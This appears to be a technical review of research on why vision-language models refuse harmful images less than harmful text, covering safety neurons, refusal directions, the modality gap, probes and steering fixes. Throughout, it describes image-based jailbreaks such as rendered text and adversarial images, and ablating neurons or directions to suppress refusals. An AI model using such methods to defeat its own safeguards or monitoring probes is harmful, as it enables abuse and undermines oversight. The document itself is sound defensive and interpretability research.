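They then corrected for the large number of tests. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons. Across models, the total ranged from 48 to 130 and averaged 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. For images, the same search found 0 to 9 neurons, even though it covered one more component of the network.

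The count may be low because refusal of images depends on many neurons that each contribute a little, so none of them would pass a test that changes one neuron at a time. The test may also be harder to pass with images. In the subspace experiments below, random changes affected refusals of images more than refusals of text. If the control neurons behaved the same way, the standard deviation of their effects would be larger for images, and a neuron with the same effect would get a lower Z.

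Two models had no image neurons, but this is much stronger evidence against a few dominant neurons in Gemma-4-31B than in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful images in VISAFE-DETECT, so there was little refusal to explain. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% by a keyword count.

The few image neurons the search found were mostly specific to the dataset used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a single neuron lowered refusals by 40 points on held-out images from VISAFE-DETECT but by 0 on VISAFE-EVAL. The researchers suspect that such neurons respond to visual patterns that recur in VISAFE-DETECT. This neuron is also a channel of the MLP's output, a weighted sum of all the block's internal units, so it may combine signals from many of them. Text neurons generalized better. Removing them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on similar requests and by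 2 to 21 points on requests from another dataset.

### Removing text neurons affects images too

The table gives refusal rates on VISAFE-EVAL before and after the researchers removed the neurons, again by holding them at their safe averages. The rates for harmful requests are averages over all eight image conditions.

| Model | Neurons found, text / image | Harmful request: before → without text neurons | Harmful picture, neutral request: before → without text neurons | Harmful picture, neutral request: without image neurons |
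|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3% → 87.2% | 89.2% → 74.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0% → 70.0% | 88.7% → 63.1% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9% → 57.9% | 50.8% → 41.6% | 56.1% |
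| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 88.3% → 45.2% | 57.8% → 44.2% | 55.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 89.3% → 40.4% | 55.4% → 31.1% | 48.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% | – |

Removing the text neurons cut refusals of harmful requests by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures paired with the neutral request by 20 points. The researchers found these neurons using text alone, so the 20-point drop suggests that images trigger refusals partly through the same pathway as text.

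The overlap seems to be only partial. Percentage points understate changes near 100%, so the scale used for d′ gives a fairer comparison. On that scale, removing the text neurons had a smaller effect on pictures than on harmful requests in every model except Qwen3.5-9B. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

Removing the image neurons raised refusals by 5 points on average, with changes from −7 to +24. The comparison with removing text neurons is uneven, because this test removes at most nine neurons and the text test removes about a hundred. A useful control would remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons as there are text neurons. Without it, part of the 20-point drop from removing text neurons could come from disrupting the model in general.

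The effect on harmful requests also doesn't always mean that the model complied. The researchers compared refusals identified by a judge model, as in the table, with those identified by set phrases. For harmful text in VISAFE-EVAL, the drop in judged refusals was only 9% as large as the drop in refusal phrases in Qwen3.5-9B, and 13% as large in its thinking version. The figure was at least 37% in the other eight models. In the two Qwen3.5-9B versions, the text neurons seem to control mainly how a refusal is worded.

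### Larger groups of neurons

Two other papers include the missing control and find a clearer effect on images by masking larger groups of neurons. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by its average activation times the length of the vector through which it affects the layer's output. In each layer, they selected the neurons that were in the top 3% for harmful requests but not for harmless ones.

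In Qwen3-VL-8B, where the earlier search had confirmed only three image neurons, masking the remaining neurons raised attack success from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image. Masking random neurons instead gave 26.1%, so the rise doesn't come from general damage. When the harm was mainly in the text, masking the remaining neurons raised attack success from 19.6% to 58.4%.

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score in two models that accept text, images and audio. They found safety neurons separately for each format, then took the ones common to all three. On requests with images, masking all the image safety neurons raised attack success from 29.7% to 59.1% in a Qwen model and from 33.7% to 51.4% in VITA. Masking only the shared neurons raised it to 52.1% and 50.5%, about 76% and 95% of the increase from masking all of them. Masking random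 neurons changed attack success by about one point. Most of the effect on image safety therefore came from neurons that also responded to harmful text and audio.

These findings are compatible with the search that found almost no image neurons, because a large group of neurons can be important even if each one has too small an effect to detect. The two papers share several authors and most of their method, so they are not fully independent. Both also took their harmful inputs from different datasets than their harmless ones, so the groups may include neurons that respond to style. But the increase in attack success shows that many of the neurons matter for safety.

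### How the researchers counted directions

Information spread over many neurons can still lie along a few directions in activation space. To look for them, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* used generalised eigenvalue decomposition, which finds directions that separate harmful from safe activations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* writes out one version of the method:

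C_harmful u = λ C_safe u.

Each matrix C describes how activations vary within one group after subtracting that group's average. For a direction u, λ is the variance of the harmful activations along u divided by that of the safe ones. The method keeps the directions with the largest λ.

The neuron study then removed the top k directions, v₁ to v_k, from the activations at one layer:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ, for i from 1 to k.

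Each term in the sum is the part of h along one direction. The formula removes exactly those k directions if they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Generalised eigenvectors usually need a further step to meet this condition. Without that step, the formula would subtract any shared part more than once.

The idea is to increase k until refusals stop falling. The table gives the changes in refusal rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percentage points, with refusals identified by set phrases. The last column is the effect on images minus the effect of removing k random directions.

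| Directions removed (k) | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions | Images, net of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The effect on text levels off at k = 5, while the effect on images is largest at k = 50. This is the basis for the claim that text safety needs about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50.

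### Why the count is weak evidence

For text, the curve levels off at a small effect. Removing up to 100 directions lowered refusals by at most 7 points. Removing 500 lowered them by 27 points, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 1,083%, so the model had largely stopped working. The low, flat curve could mean that the method missed the directions that control refusal.

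*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. Under this test, t directions are enough to control a behaviour if adding them reliably produces it, removing them reliably suppresses it, and further directions bring little improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for safety refusals, but even five weren't enough when the model had been told to refuse everything. By this test, the small effect on text in Qwen2.5-VL doesn't support a count of five.

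Two differences in method may explain why text refusals were so hard to remove. Wang and colleagues removed directions throughout the middle third of the network, whereas if directions are removed at only one layer, later layers can rebuild the signal. The decomposition could also have missed a strong refusal direction if the neuron study used the version above. In that version, two groups with the same spread but different averages have λ = 1 in every direction, so the method would not rank the difference of means, which most refusal studies use, above any other direction.

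The results for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking better support a low number of directions for text. Removing 5 directions lowered its refusals by 48 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 52. But the paper gives no result for removing only one direction from this model, so the number could be lower than five.

For images, random directions account for most of the growth. Between k = 5 and k = 50, the effect in Qwen2.5-VL grew by 20 points, while the effect of random directions grew by 14. The researchers point out that the net effect still grew from 22 to 28 points, but it was already 25 points with one direction and stayed between 22 and 28 throughout. Subtracting the random effect is only a rough correction, since the two effects may not be additive. Even so, the table is more consistent with one important direction than with 50. It doesn't show that one direction controls refusal of images, because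 many refusals may remain after that direction is removed.

The paper reports no random baseline for the other three models with image results, all versions of Qwen3-VL. From k = 5 to k = 50, the effect on images grew by 35 points in the 2B model, 15 in the 8B model and 9 in the 32B model. If random directions added about 14 points, as in Qwen2.5-VL, only the 2B model would show clear growth beyond chance. The paper classes all four models as adapted, so no results from the models it calls natively multimodal support the count of 50.

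The comparison also uses different layers for text and images in three of these four models (layers 12 and 20 in Qwen2.5-VL, for example). Qwen3-VL-8B allows a fairer comparison because both results come from layer 12. The effect on text grew from 2 to 7 points, and the effect on images grew from 4 to 19. This is some evidence of a real difference, but the baseline is missing here too.

A high count might also reflect the variety of the images more than how the model represents harm. The harmful images cover 21 categories, and pictures vary in background, lighting and style as well as in what they show. So separating BeaverTails-V from COCO could take many directions even if a model represented harm along only one. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish the dimensions specific to safety from those of visual content in general.

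*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* gives another reason not to equate these directions with refusal. It removed directions found with a similar decomposition, and attack success fell from 25–40% to below 10%. Its harmful group was made up of inputs that had produced harmful answers, so the directions may have captured what made the attacks work. The method also adds back part of a typical harmless activation, which could account for some of the improvement.

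### What many directions would mean for a probe

The number of directions needed to remove a behaviour can differ from the number needed to read a label. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a label is hidden from every linear probe exactly when the altered activations have no covariance with it. For a yes-or-no label such as harmful or harmless, that covariance is a single vector, proportional to the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations. After a projection removes this vector, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, even if harm affects 50 dimensions. So removing 50 directions one after another doesn't measure how well one direction can detect harm.

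A probe's performance depends on whether different kinds of harm share a direction. Suppose there are m equally common kinds of harmful image, and each shifts the activation by 6 standard deviations along its own direction, at right angles to the others. The best single direction is equally close to all of them, and each kind shifts the activation by 6/√m standard deviations along it. The table gives the share of harmful images that a probe using this direction would catch if its threshold flagged 5% of harmless ones. The numbers are invented.

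| Kinds of harm (m) | Shift along the best single direction | Harmful images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 21% |

With 50 kinds of harm, 50 probes, one for each kind, would still catch more than 99% at the same overall rate of false alarms. The model would represent the harm clearly, but one linear score would miss most of it. A direction trained on text could do even worse on some kinds. For instance, it might detect weapons but miss drugs, and an average over all categories could hide this.

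Work on text models suggests that several distinct directions can have similar effects on behaviour. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal spans a cone with several dimensions instead of a single line. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for 11 sets of refusals were distinct, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A probe built from one set might therefore miss inputs from another, even if both directions steer equally well.

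An ablation curve could also grow slowly if harm lies along one direction that the decomposition fails to isolate. Each extra direction would then overlap with it slightly and remove a little more of it, and a single-direction probe would work well. The large effect of the first image direction in Qwen2.5-VL and MARS's success with one direction from text both fit this explanation better than they fit many separate signals. Neither result rules out a mixture, in which one shared direction carries part of the harm and each category adds its own direction.

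Researchers could distinguish these cases by training probes on labelled images and limiting them to 1, 5 or 50 directions. They would then compare detection rates for each kind of harm on images from a dataset not used in training. If one direction did nearly as well as 50 in every category, a single-direction probe would be adequate, but researchers would still need to find out whether text can supply that direction. If one direction did well only on some categories, a monitor would need several probes, and probably harmful images to train them.

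## From the gap to refusals: correlation, matched requests and intervention

Images shift a model's activations, and many models refuse less when a request includes an image, but these two effects could have separate causes. For example, requests are often less clear in pictures than in words, and most models get far more safety training on text than on images. To show that the gap itself weakens refusals, researchers would have to change its size while keeping everything else the same. Yang and colleagues came closest in May 2025, when they trained models with and without an extra term that pulls image tokens towards text.

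### Models with larger gaps give more unsafe answers

They began by comparing existing models on the Modality Integration Rate (MIR). Its formula, over all layers k, is

MIR = log Σ_k { ‖μ_image − μ_text‖² + Tr[C_image + C_text − 2(C_image C_text)^½] }.

Here μ is the mean and C the covariance of the rescaled image or text tokens at a layer. The unsafe rate comes from a safety classifier's judgments of replies to 750 harmful prompts in HADES, each paired with a related picture from the web.

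Across five fine-tuned models, the MIR correlated with the unsafe rate at 0.71. The MIR measured straight after pretraining correlated with the final unsafe rate at 0.78 and with the final MIR at 0.93. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap arises in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

Five models are too few to establish this, since a correlation of 0.71 across five points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.98. The models aren't independent either. An appendix lists the MIR of five existing checkpoints, and four of them are versions of LLaVA-1.5 from only two pretraining runs. Fine-tuning also changed the gap more than the word "persists" suggests. Two 7B versions of LLaVA had the same MIR, 3.35, after pretraining. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 3.09, while LoRA, which trains small added matrices, raised it to 3.81.

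### Shrinking the gap during pretraining

The training experiment is more informative because it compares versions of the same model. The method, ReGap, works while only the projector is learning. It adds the average squared distance between every image token v and every text token t of the same example, at the point where they enter the language model:

L_sim = (1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b ‖v_a − t_b‖²

L_total = L_pre + α L_sim.

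L_pre is the usual captioning loss, and α is a constant that brings the two terms to a similar size.

Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching between the formats, but the formula does something simpler. If t̄ is the average of the caption's text tokens, then

L_sim = (1/m) Σ_a ‖v_a − t̄‖² + (1/n) Σ_b ‖t_b − t̄‖².

The second part is constant because the text embeddings are frozen. The loss therefore pulls every image token towards the same point, whichever part of the picture it represents, and only the captioning loss keeps the tokens distinct. The pull also shortens unusually long image vectors. A control that only rescaled the image tokens would show how much of the benefit comes from their length.

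ReGap lowered the MIR of the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 3.81 to 1.85, below that of every existing checkpoint in the appendix. The table gives the unsafe rates and includes Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, as the text-only comparison.

| Test | Where the harm appears | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated images | typed prompt and image | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
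| HADES, adversarial images | typed prompt | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, web images | typed prompt and image | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | image | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | image | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | image | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep, rendered text | image | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

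The unsafe rate fell by 5.6 points on average. The difference between LLaVA and its text-only language model is 38 points, so ReGap recovered about 15% of it. Some of those 38 points may come from LLaVA's fine-tuning rather than from images. Even so, if the gap at the input were the main cause of lost refusals, such a large reduction in the gap should have recovered more.

The improvement was also uneven, averaging 10.8 points on HADES, where the typed prompt states the harm, and 1.6 points on the other tests, where the harm is in the image. CMRM, which subtracts the average shift caused by an image, shows a similar pattern in the same table. It lowered the unsafe rate by 8 to 18 points on HADES but raised it by 3.8 points on FigStep. In this model, then, bringing image activations closer to text activations mostly helps it refuse requests whose typed prompt already states the harm.

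Results for two other models were stronger. In ShareGPT4V, ReGap cut the average unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6%, including a fall from 46.9% to 35.1% on FigStep. In MiniGPT-4, the rate on HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. Most of that fall came from adversarial images, which attackers optimise to produce harmful answers. If those images were tuned to the original model, any retraining could have made them less effective.

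ReGap slightly lowered the average score on ten tests of general ability, from 49.6 to 48.5. Applying the extra term deeper in the network worked less well. On HADES with web images, the unsafe rate was 52.0% with the term at the input, 63.2% over the first three layers and 63.5% at the last layer. This difference is hard to interpret because the projector could affect those layers only indirectly.

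### Whether the image version is just vaguer

A different approach keeps the model fixed and changes the format of the request. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models refused 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench in typed form and in a version that includes an image. The refusal rate was lower for the image version by an average of 31.61 percentage points in four open models. It was also lower by 26 and 22 points in two closed models, which few of the other results here cover.

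| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Past refusal boundary, text | Past refusal boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | – | – |

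Fewer refusals of the image version could simply mean that it conveys the harmful intent less clearly. Zhang and colleagues made two checks. First, they had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The models judged the intent to be the same for 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs.

However, the printed instructions for this check give the judges only the text part of the image version. If that text already conveyed the whole intent, the drop in refusals shows the effect of adding an image but provides little evidence about harm that only an image reveals. If it didn't, the judges couldn't tell whether the image supplied the rest.

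The second check covered the answers the open models gave when they failed to refuse. GPT-5.4-mini rated 83% to 98% of these answers as at least partly addressing the original typed request, so the models had usually interpreted the request correctly. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the models had recognised the request as harmful. A typed request may also contain alarming words that its image version lacks, even when both are requests for the same thing, and neither check measures that.

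The size of the drop is uncertain too. In a later test on 772 requests from what appears to be the same set, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 25.4% of the image versions without any defence, compared with 0.6% in the table. The four open models averaged 38.1% in that test, which would make the drop about 19 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its refusal judge also counts a reply as a refusal if it only describes the image, so small changes in the judging could change the refusal rates a lot.

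Rendering text as an image avoids the problem of missing words. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, a safety reminder stopped every typed attack on LLaVA-CoT but only some of those drawn as images. Without the reminder, typed attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time and drawn ones 70.1%, so the format mattered more once the model had been told to refuse. With each of five other reminders, including one that told the model to treat words in an image as if they were typed, attacks still succeeded at least 25.2% of the time on LLaVA-CoT and at least 22.9% on R1-OneVision.

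Vagueness can hardly explain this difference. But LLaVA-CoT got no image in the typed condition and so ran without its multimodal reasoning mode, which means the conditions differed in more than format. FigStep's images also often show a numbered list with blank items that the user asks the model to fill in, which may encourage compliance. And tests with rendered text don't show whether a model would recognise a photograph of a weapon as dangerous.

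### Pushing activations across a refusal boundary

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether the model's refusal mechanism still works when a request includes an image. They used a difference-of-means direction from text, pointing from harmless requests to harmful ones that the model refused. The test had four steps:

1. Choose the layer where refused harmful texts and harmless texts have the lowest average cosine similarity. This was layer 23 in LLaVA-1.5, 29 in LLaVA-1.6, 24 in Qwen2.5-VL and 30 in Llama-3.2.
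2. Take 20 harmless requests with images and push each activation along the direction, searching for the smallest push that makes the model refuse.
3. Use the median of these pushes as the refusal boundary for requests with images.
4. Apply a push of that size to 50 harmless requests with images, along the direction, against it, or at right angles to it.

Pushing along the direction made the models refuse 68% to 92% of these harmless requests. They refused 0% to 8% when pushed the opposite way and 0% to 18% when pushed at right angles. A direction learned from text can therefore still cause refusals when an image is present, which agrees with the results from MARS. The high refusal rate alone is weak evidence because the size of the push was chosen to produce refusals, so the comparison with the other two directions is more useful.

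Most of the harmful requests with images fell short of the boundary (last column of the table). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact and that images shift harmful requests to the wrong side of the boundary.

That conclusion is only a partial explanation, because a request that the model is about to answer will tend to lie on the "answer" side of the boundary whatever the reason for answering. The same limitation applies to Zou and colleagues' link between the shift and successful attacks. In the table, the share of requests past the boundary closely follows the refusal rate, as one would expect if both measure the model's decision.

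The boundary also differs between formats. Zhang and colleagues estimated it separately for text and for requests with images because the push needed to cause a refusal differed. So a threshold chosen on text might not transfer even if the direction does, which is the same offset problem as before.

They then fine-tuned the models to move harmful requests with images past the boundary and keep harmless ones where they were. With 200 training pairs, refusals of held-out harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 99.8%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed below 4%. On SaLAD, a set of everyday safety problems not used in training, refusals rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. Such selective refusals from so little data suggest that the activations already contained a usable sign of the harm. But the training data labelled the harmful requests, so this result doesn't explain why the original models answered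 them.

In a comparison more relevant to the gap, Zhang and colleagues also trained only the connector between the image encoder and the language model, leaving the language model's refusal mechanism unchanged. The refusal rate averaged 70.8%, so changing how images enter the model can restore many refusals. However, because this training rewarded refusals directly, the connector may have learned a signal for "refuse" without making image activations resemble text activations.

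### Changing the words and keeping the picture

Xiao and colleagues removed the format difference altogether by rewording a request while keeping the same unsafe picture, using 300 generated pictures from MM-SafetyBench. Activations for the explicit wording lay much further towards refusal at layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 30 of Gemma-3-12B, so explicit words matter independently of the format difference.

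The result doesn't rule out the gap as a contributing cause. Text can compensate for the model's poor handling of a harmful image, and the experiment doesn't show why the image alone was too weak a signal.

To find out whether the missing signal could be supplied, they subtracted the average activation of requests that the models failed to refuse from the average for explicit harmful text that they did refuse:

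v = mean(refused harmful text) − mean(unrefused requests with images).

They added v to the unrefused requests at the same layer. The effect was measured on a scale that rises with the probability p of a refusal word at the start of the reply:

refusal score = log[p / (1 − p)].

Many of these directions raised the score substantially, especially in the layers where refusal is easiest to trigger (mainly 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL and 20 to 48 in Gemma).

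Adding v was likely to raise the refusal score, because it gives the unrefused requests, on average, the same activation as the refused texts at the layer and position where v was computed. Its effect on harmless requests is a better test. In most layers, v raised their refusal score too. At layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 15 in Gemma, just before the layers where refusal is easiest to trigger, the effect was much larger on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This suggests that the harmful requests already contained something that the harmless ones lacked, and that adding v at the right layer helped the model act on it.

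Xiao and colleagues selected the direction with the largest difference between the two effects. They then trained only this vector to reduce its influence on harmless requests. The table shows results for both versions. VLSBench pairs innocuous questions with unsafe images. In SIUO, the text and the image are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The first three result columns give rates of unsafe answers, so lower is better, and the last two measure general ability.

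| Model and direction | VLSBench | SIUO | FigStep | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 34.1% | 46.7% | 28.6% | 64.4 | 2390 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 3.9% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 64.7 | 2371 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, refined | 1.5% | 19.8% | 8.2% | 65.0 | 2389 |
| Gemma-3-12B, none | 69.4% | 68.9% | 31.8% | 62.8 | 2111 |
| Gemma-3-12B, original | 1.3% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 56.0 | 2002 |
| Gemma-3-12B, refined | 3.0% | 23.4% | 1.0% | 62.3 | 2084 |

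The original direction alone produced most of the safety gain. It had little effect on general ability in Qwen3-VL, but it lowered Gemma's MM-Vet score by 6.8 points, and refining the direction recovered almost all of that loss. Training the refined vector used every MM-Vet question as a harmless example, so MME is the fairer test of its side effects. When the harmful examples came from SIUO instead of VLSBench, still only 3.2% of Qwen3-VL's answers and 2.7% of Gemma's on VLSBench were unsafe, so the direction doesn't depend on one dataset.

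On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. A constant push towards refusal would not have raised this share, so the gain wasn't only more refusals.

This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between positions and refusals, but it doesn't show that the gap is the cause. The vector v contains every average difference between the two sets of requests, including explicit wording, subject matter and format. Xu and colleagues' reconstruction test has the same problem. A vector computed only from harmless text and matching harmless images would be a helpful control in both cases.

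### Too little attention to the harmful part of an image

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* offers a rival explanation to the modality gap, that models fail to refuse unsafe images because they give too little attention to the risky region. Xiao and colleagues found that harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text tokens. When the models failed to refuse an unsafe image, the image tokens representing harmful content received only 2.98% of the attention that went to the image.

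These percentages aren't directly comparable. One harmful word in a 20-word request makes up 5% of the text, whereas a small object may cover 1% or 2% of an image. Harmful image tokens could get a low share of total attention even if each gets more than the average token. The comparison would need to adjust for the number of harmful tokens in each format.

Park and Choi (2025), in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from the same project as *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, looked at what changes when attention increases. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of safe objects, such as chairs, and unsafe ones, such as explosives. They measured how well the last-token activations separated the two groups with the Fisher ratio:

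FDR = (μ_safe − μ_unsafe)ᵀ (C_safe + C_unsafe + εI)⁻¹ (μ_safe − μ_unsafe).

The ratio is large when the averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable.

Adding a short summary of the picture increased both the attention to the object and the separation. The new words in the summary could explain the greater separation without any change in attention. As a control, Park and Choi removed the picture and kept the summary. The separation was lower than with both, so the picture contributed something the summary did not.

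That control makes the attention account more plausible, but the experiment didn't change attention directly. Words that indicate what to look for could cause both the stronger attention and the better separation. A more direct test would raise attention to the harmful patches without adding any words and check whether the model refuses.

The attention account also makes a different prediction about the gap. If image tokens already contain the harm in a usable form, making them more like text tokens won't help much unless later tokens also attend to them. ReGap's small effect on FigStep in LLaVA would fit this prediction, but its larger effect in ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture, fits less well.

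### When harmful text succeeds more often

In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on 100,440 pairs of images and questions in ten languages. On average, attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time when the text stated the harm and 32.25% when the image did, the reverse of what would be expected if images always weakened safety by hiding harm. Among the image attacks, pictures alone succeeded 21.21% of the time, rendered text 35.49%, and the two together 40.05%.

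This doesn't contradict the drop on matched requests, because the two sets contain different requests from different sources. Every text attack also included a harmless image. If the presence of an image weakens refusals, it could have raised attack success in both sets, but the benchmark has no text-only condition for measuring the increase.

An attack also fails if the model doesn't understand it. A model that misunderstands a picture may give a harmless answer, which counts as safe even though the model didn't refuse. Results across languages give some support for this. Models read images best in English and Chinese, and image attacks succeeded slightly more often in those two languages (34.4%) than in the other eight (31.7%). Text attacks succeeded less often in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the other eight (47.9%).

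The Qwen models suggest that the pattern is changing. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, the success rate of text attacks fell from 69.8% to 33.3%, while the rate for image attacks fell only from 37.4% to 29.1%. In English and Chinese, image attacks on Qwen3-VL already succeeded slightly more often than text attacks (26.4% versus 23.8%). These results would be expected if newer safety training works better on text than on images. If so, a model could become safer overall while the difference between formats gets worse.

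### A shared cause or two problems that occur together

Text probes and refusals could fail on the same images for at least three reasons. The model's activations may not represent the harm, so neither the probe nor the refusal mechanism has a signal to detect. The image may add an offset that moves the request away from the region where text triggers refusal and also shifts its probe score toward harmless. Or the model may comply for some other reason, and a probe at the final token may score the request as harmless because it partly measures whether the model will comply. In this last case, the failure to refuse causes the probe to fail, and the gap need not be involved.

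The offset is a plausible shared cause when the typed text states the harm. ReGap and CMRM both reduced the difference between image and text activations in LLaVA and helped mainly on such requests. Even on those requests, ReGap left the unsafe rate on HADES with web images at 52%, twice that of the text-only model.

When only the image shows the harm, the evidence for a shared offset is weaker. Shrinking the gap helped much less in these cases, while explicit wording or a vector from refused text helped a great deal. Nobody ran a harmfulness probe on Xiao and colleagues' sample of failures, but one would probably miss the 37% in which the reply seemed to overlook the risk and might still work on the other 63%.

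Probe errors and failures to refuse can also occur independently, so fixing one need not fix the other. In Gemma 3, images moved activations towards refusal, so an uncorrected text probe would probably give too many false alarms, yet the model still answered most requests that included unsafe pictures. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that nine standard methods could produce directions that detect harm arising only from the combination of an image and a text, but that those directions did not cleanly control refusal.

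The probe's failures and the model's failures to refuse probably overlap without having a single cause. To measure the overlap, researchers could record refusals and a frozen text probe's scores for the same requests with and without an image, and with explicit and indirect wording. They could then subtract the average shift caused by harmless images from the activations, before the layers where refusal starts. If refusals and probe accuracy recovered together on requests whose harm appears only in the image, the gap would be a common cause. MARS doesn't settle this, because it leaves the shift in place for later layers.
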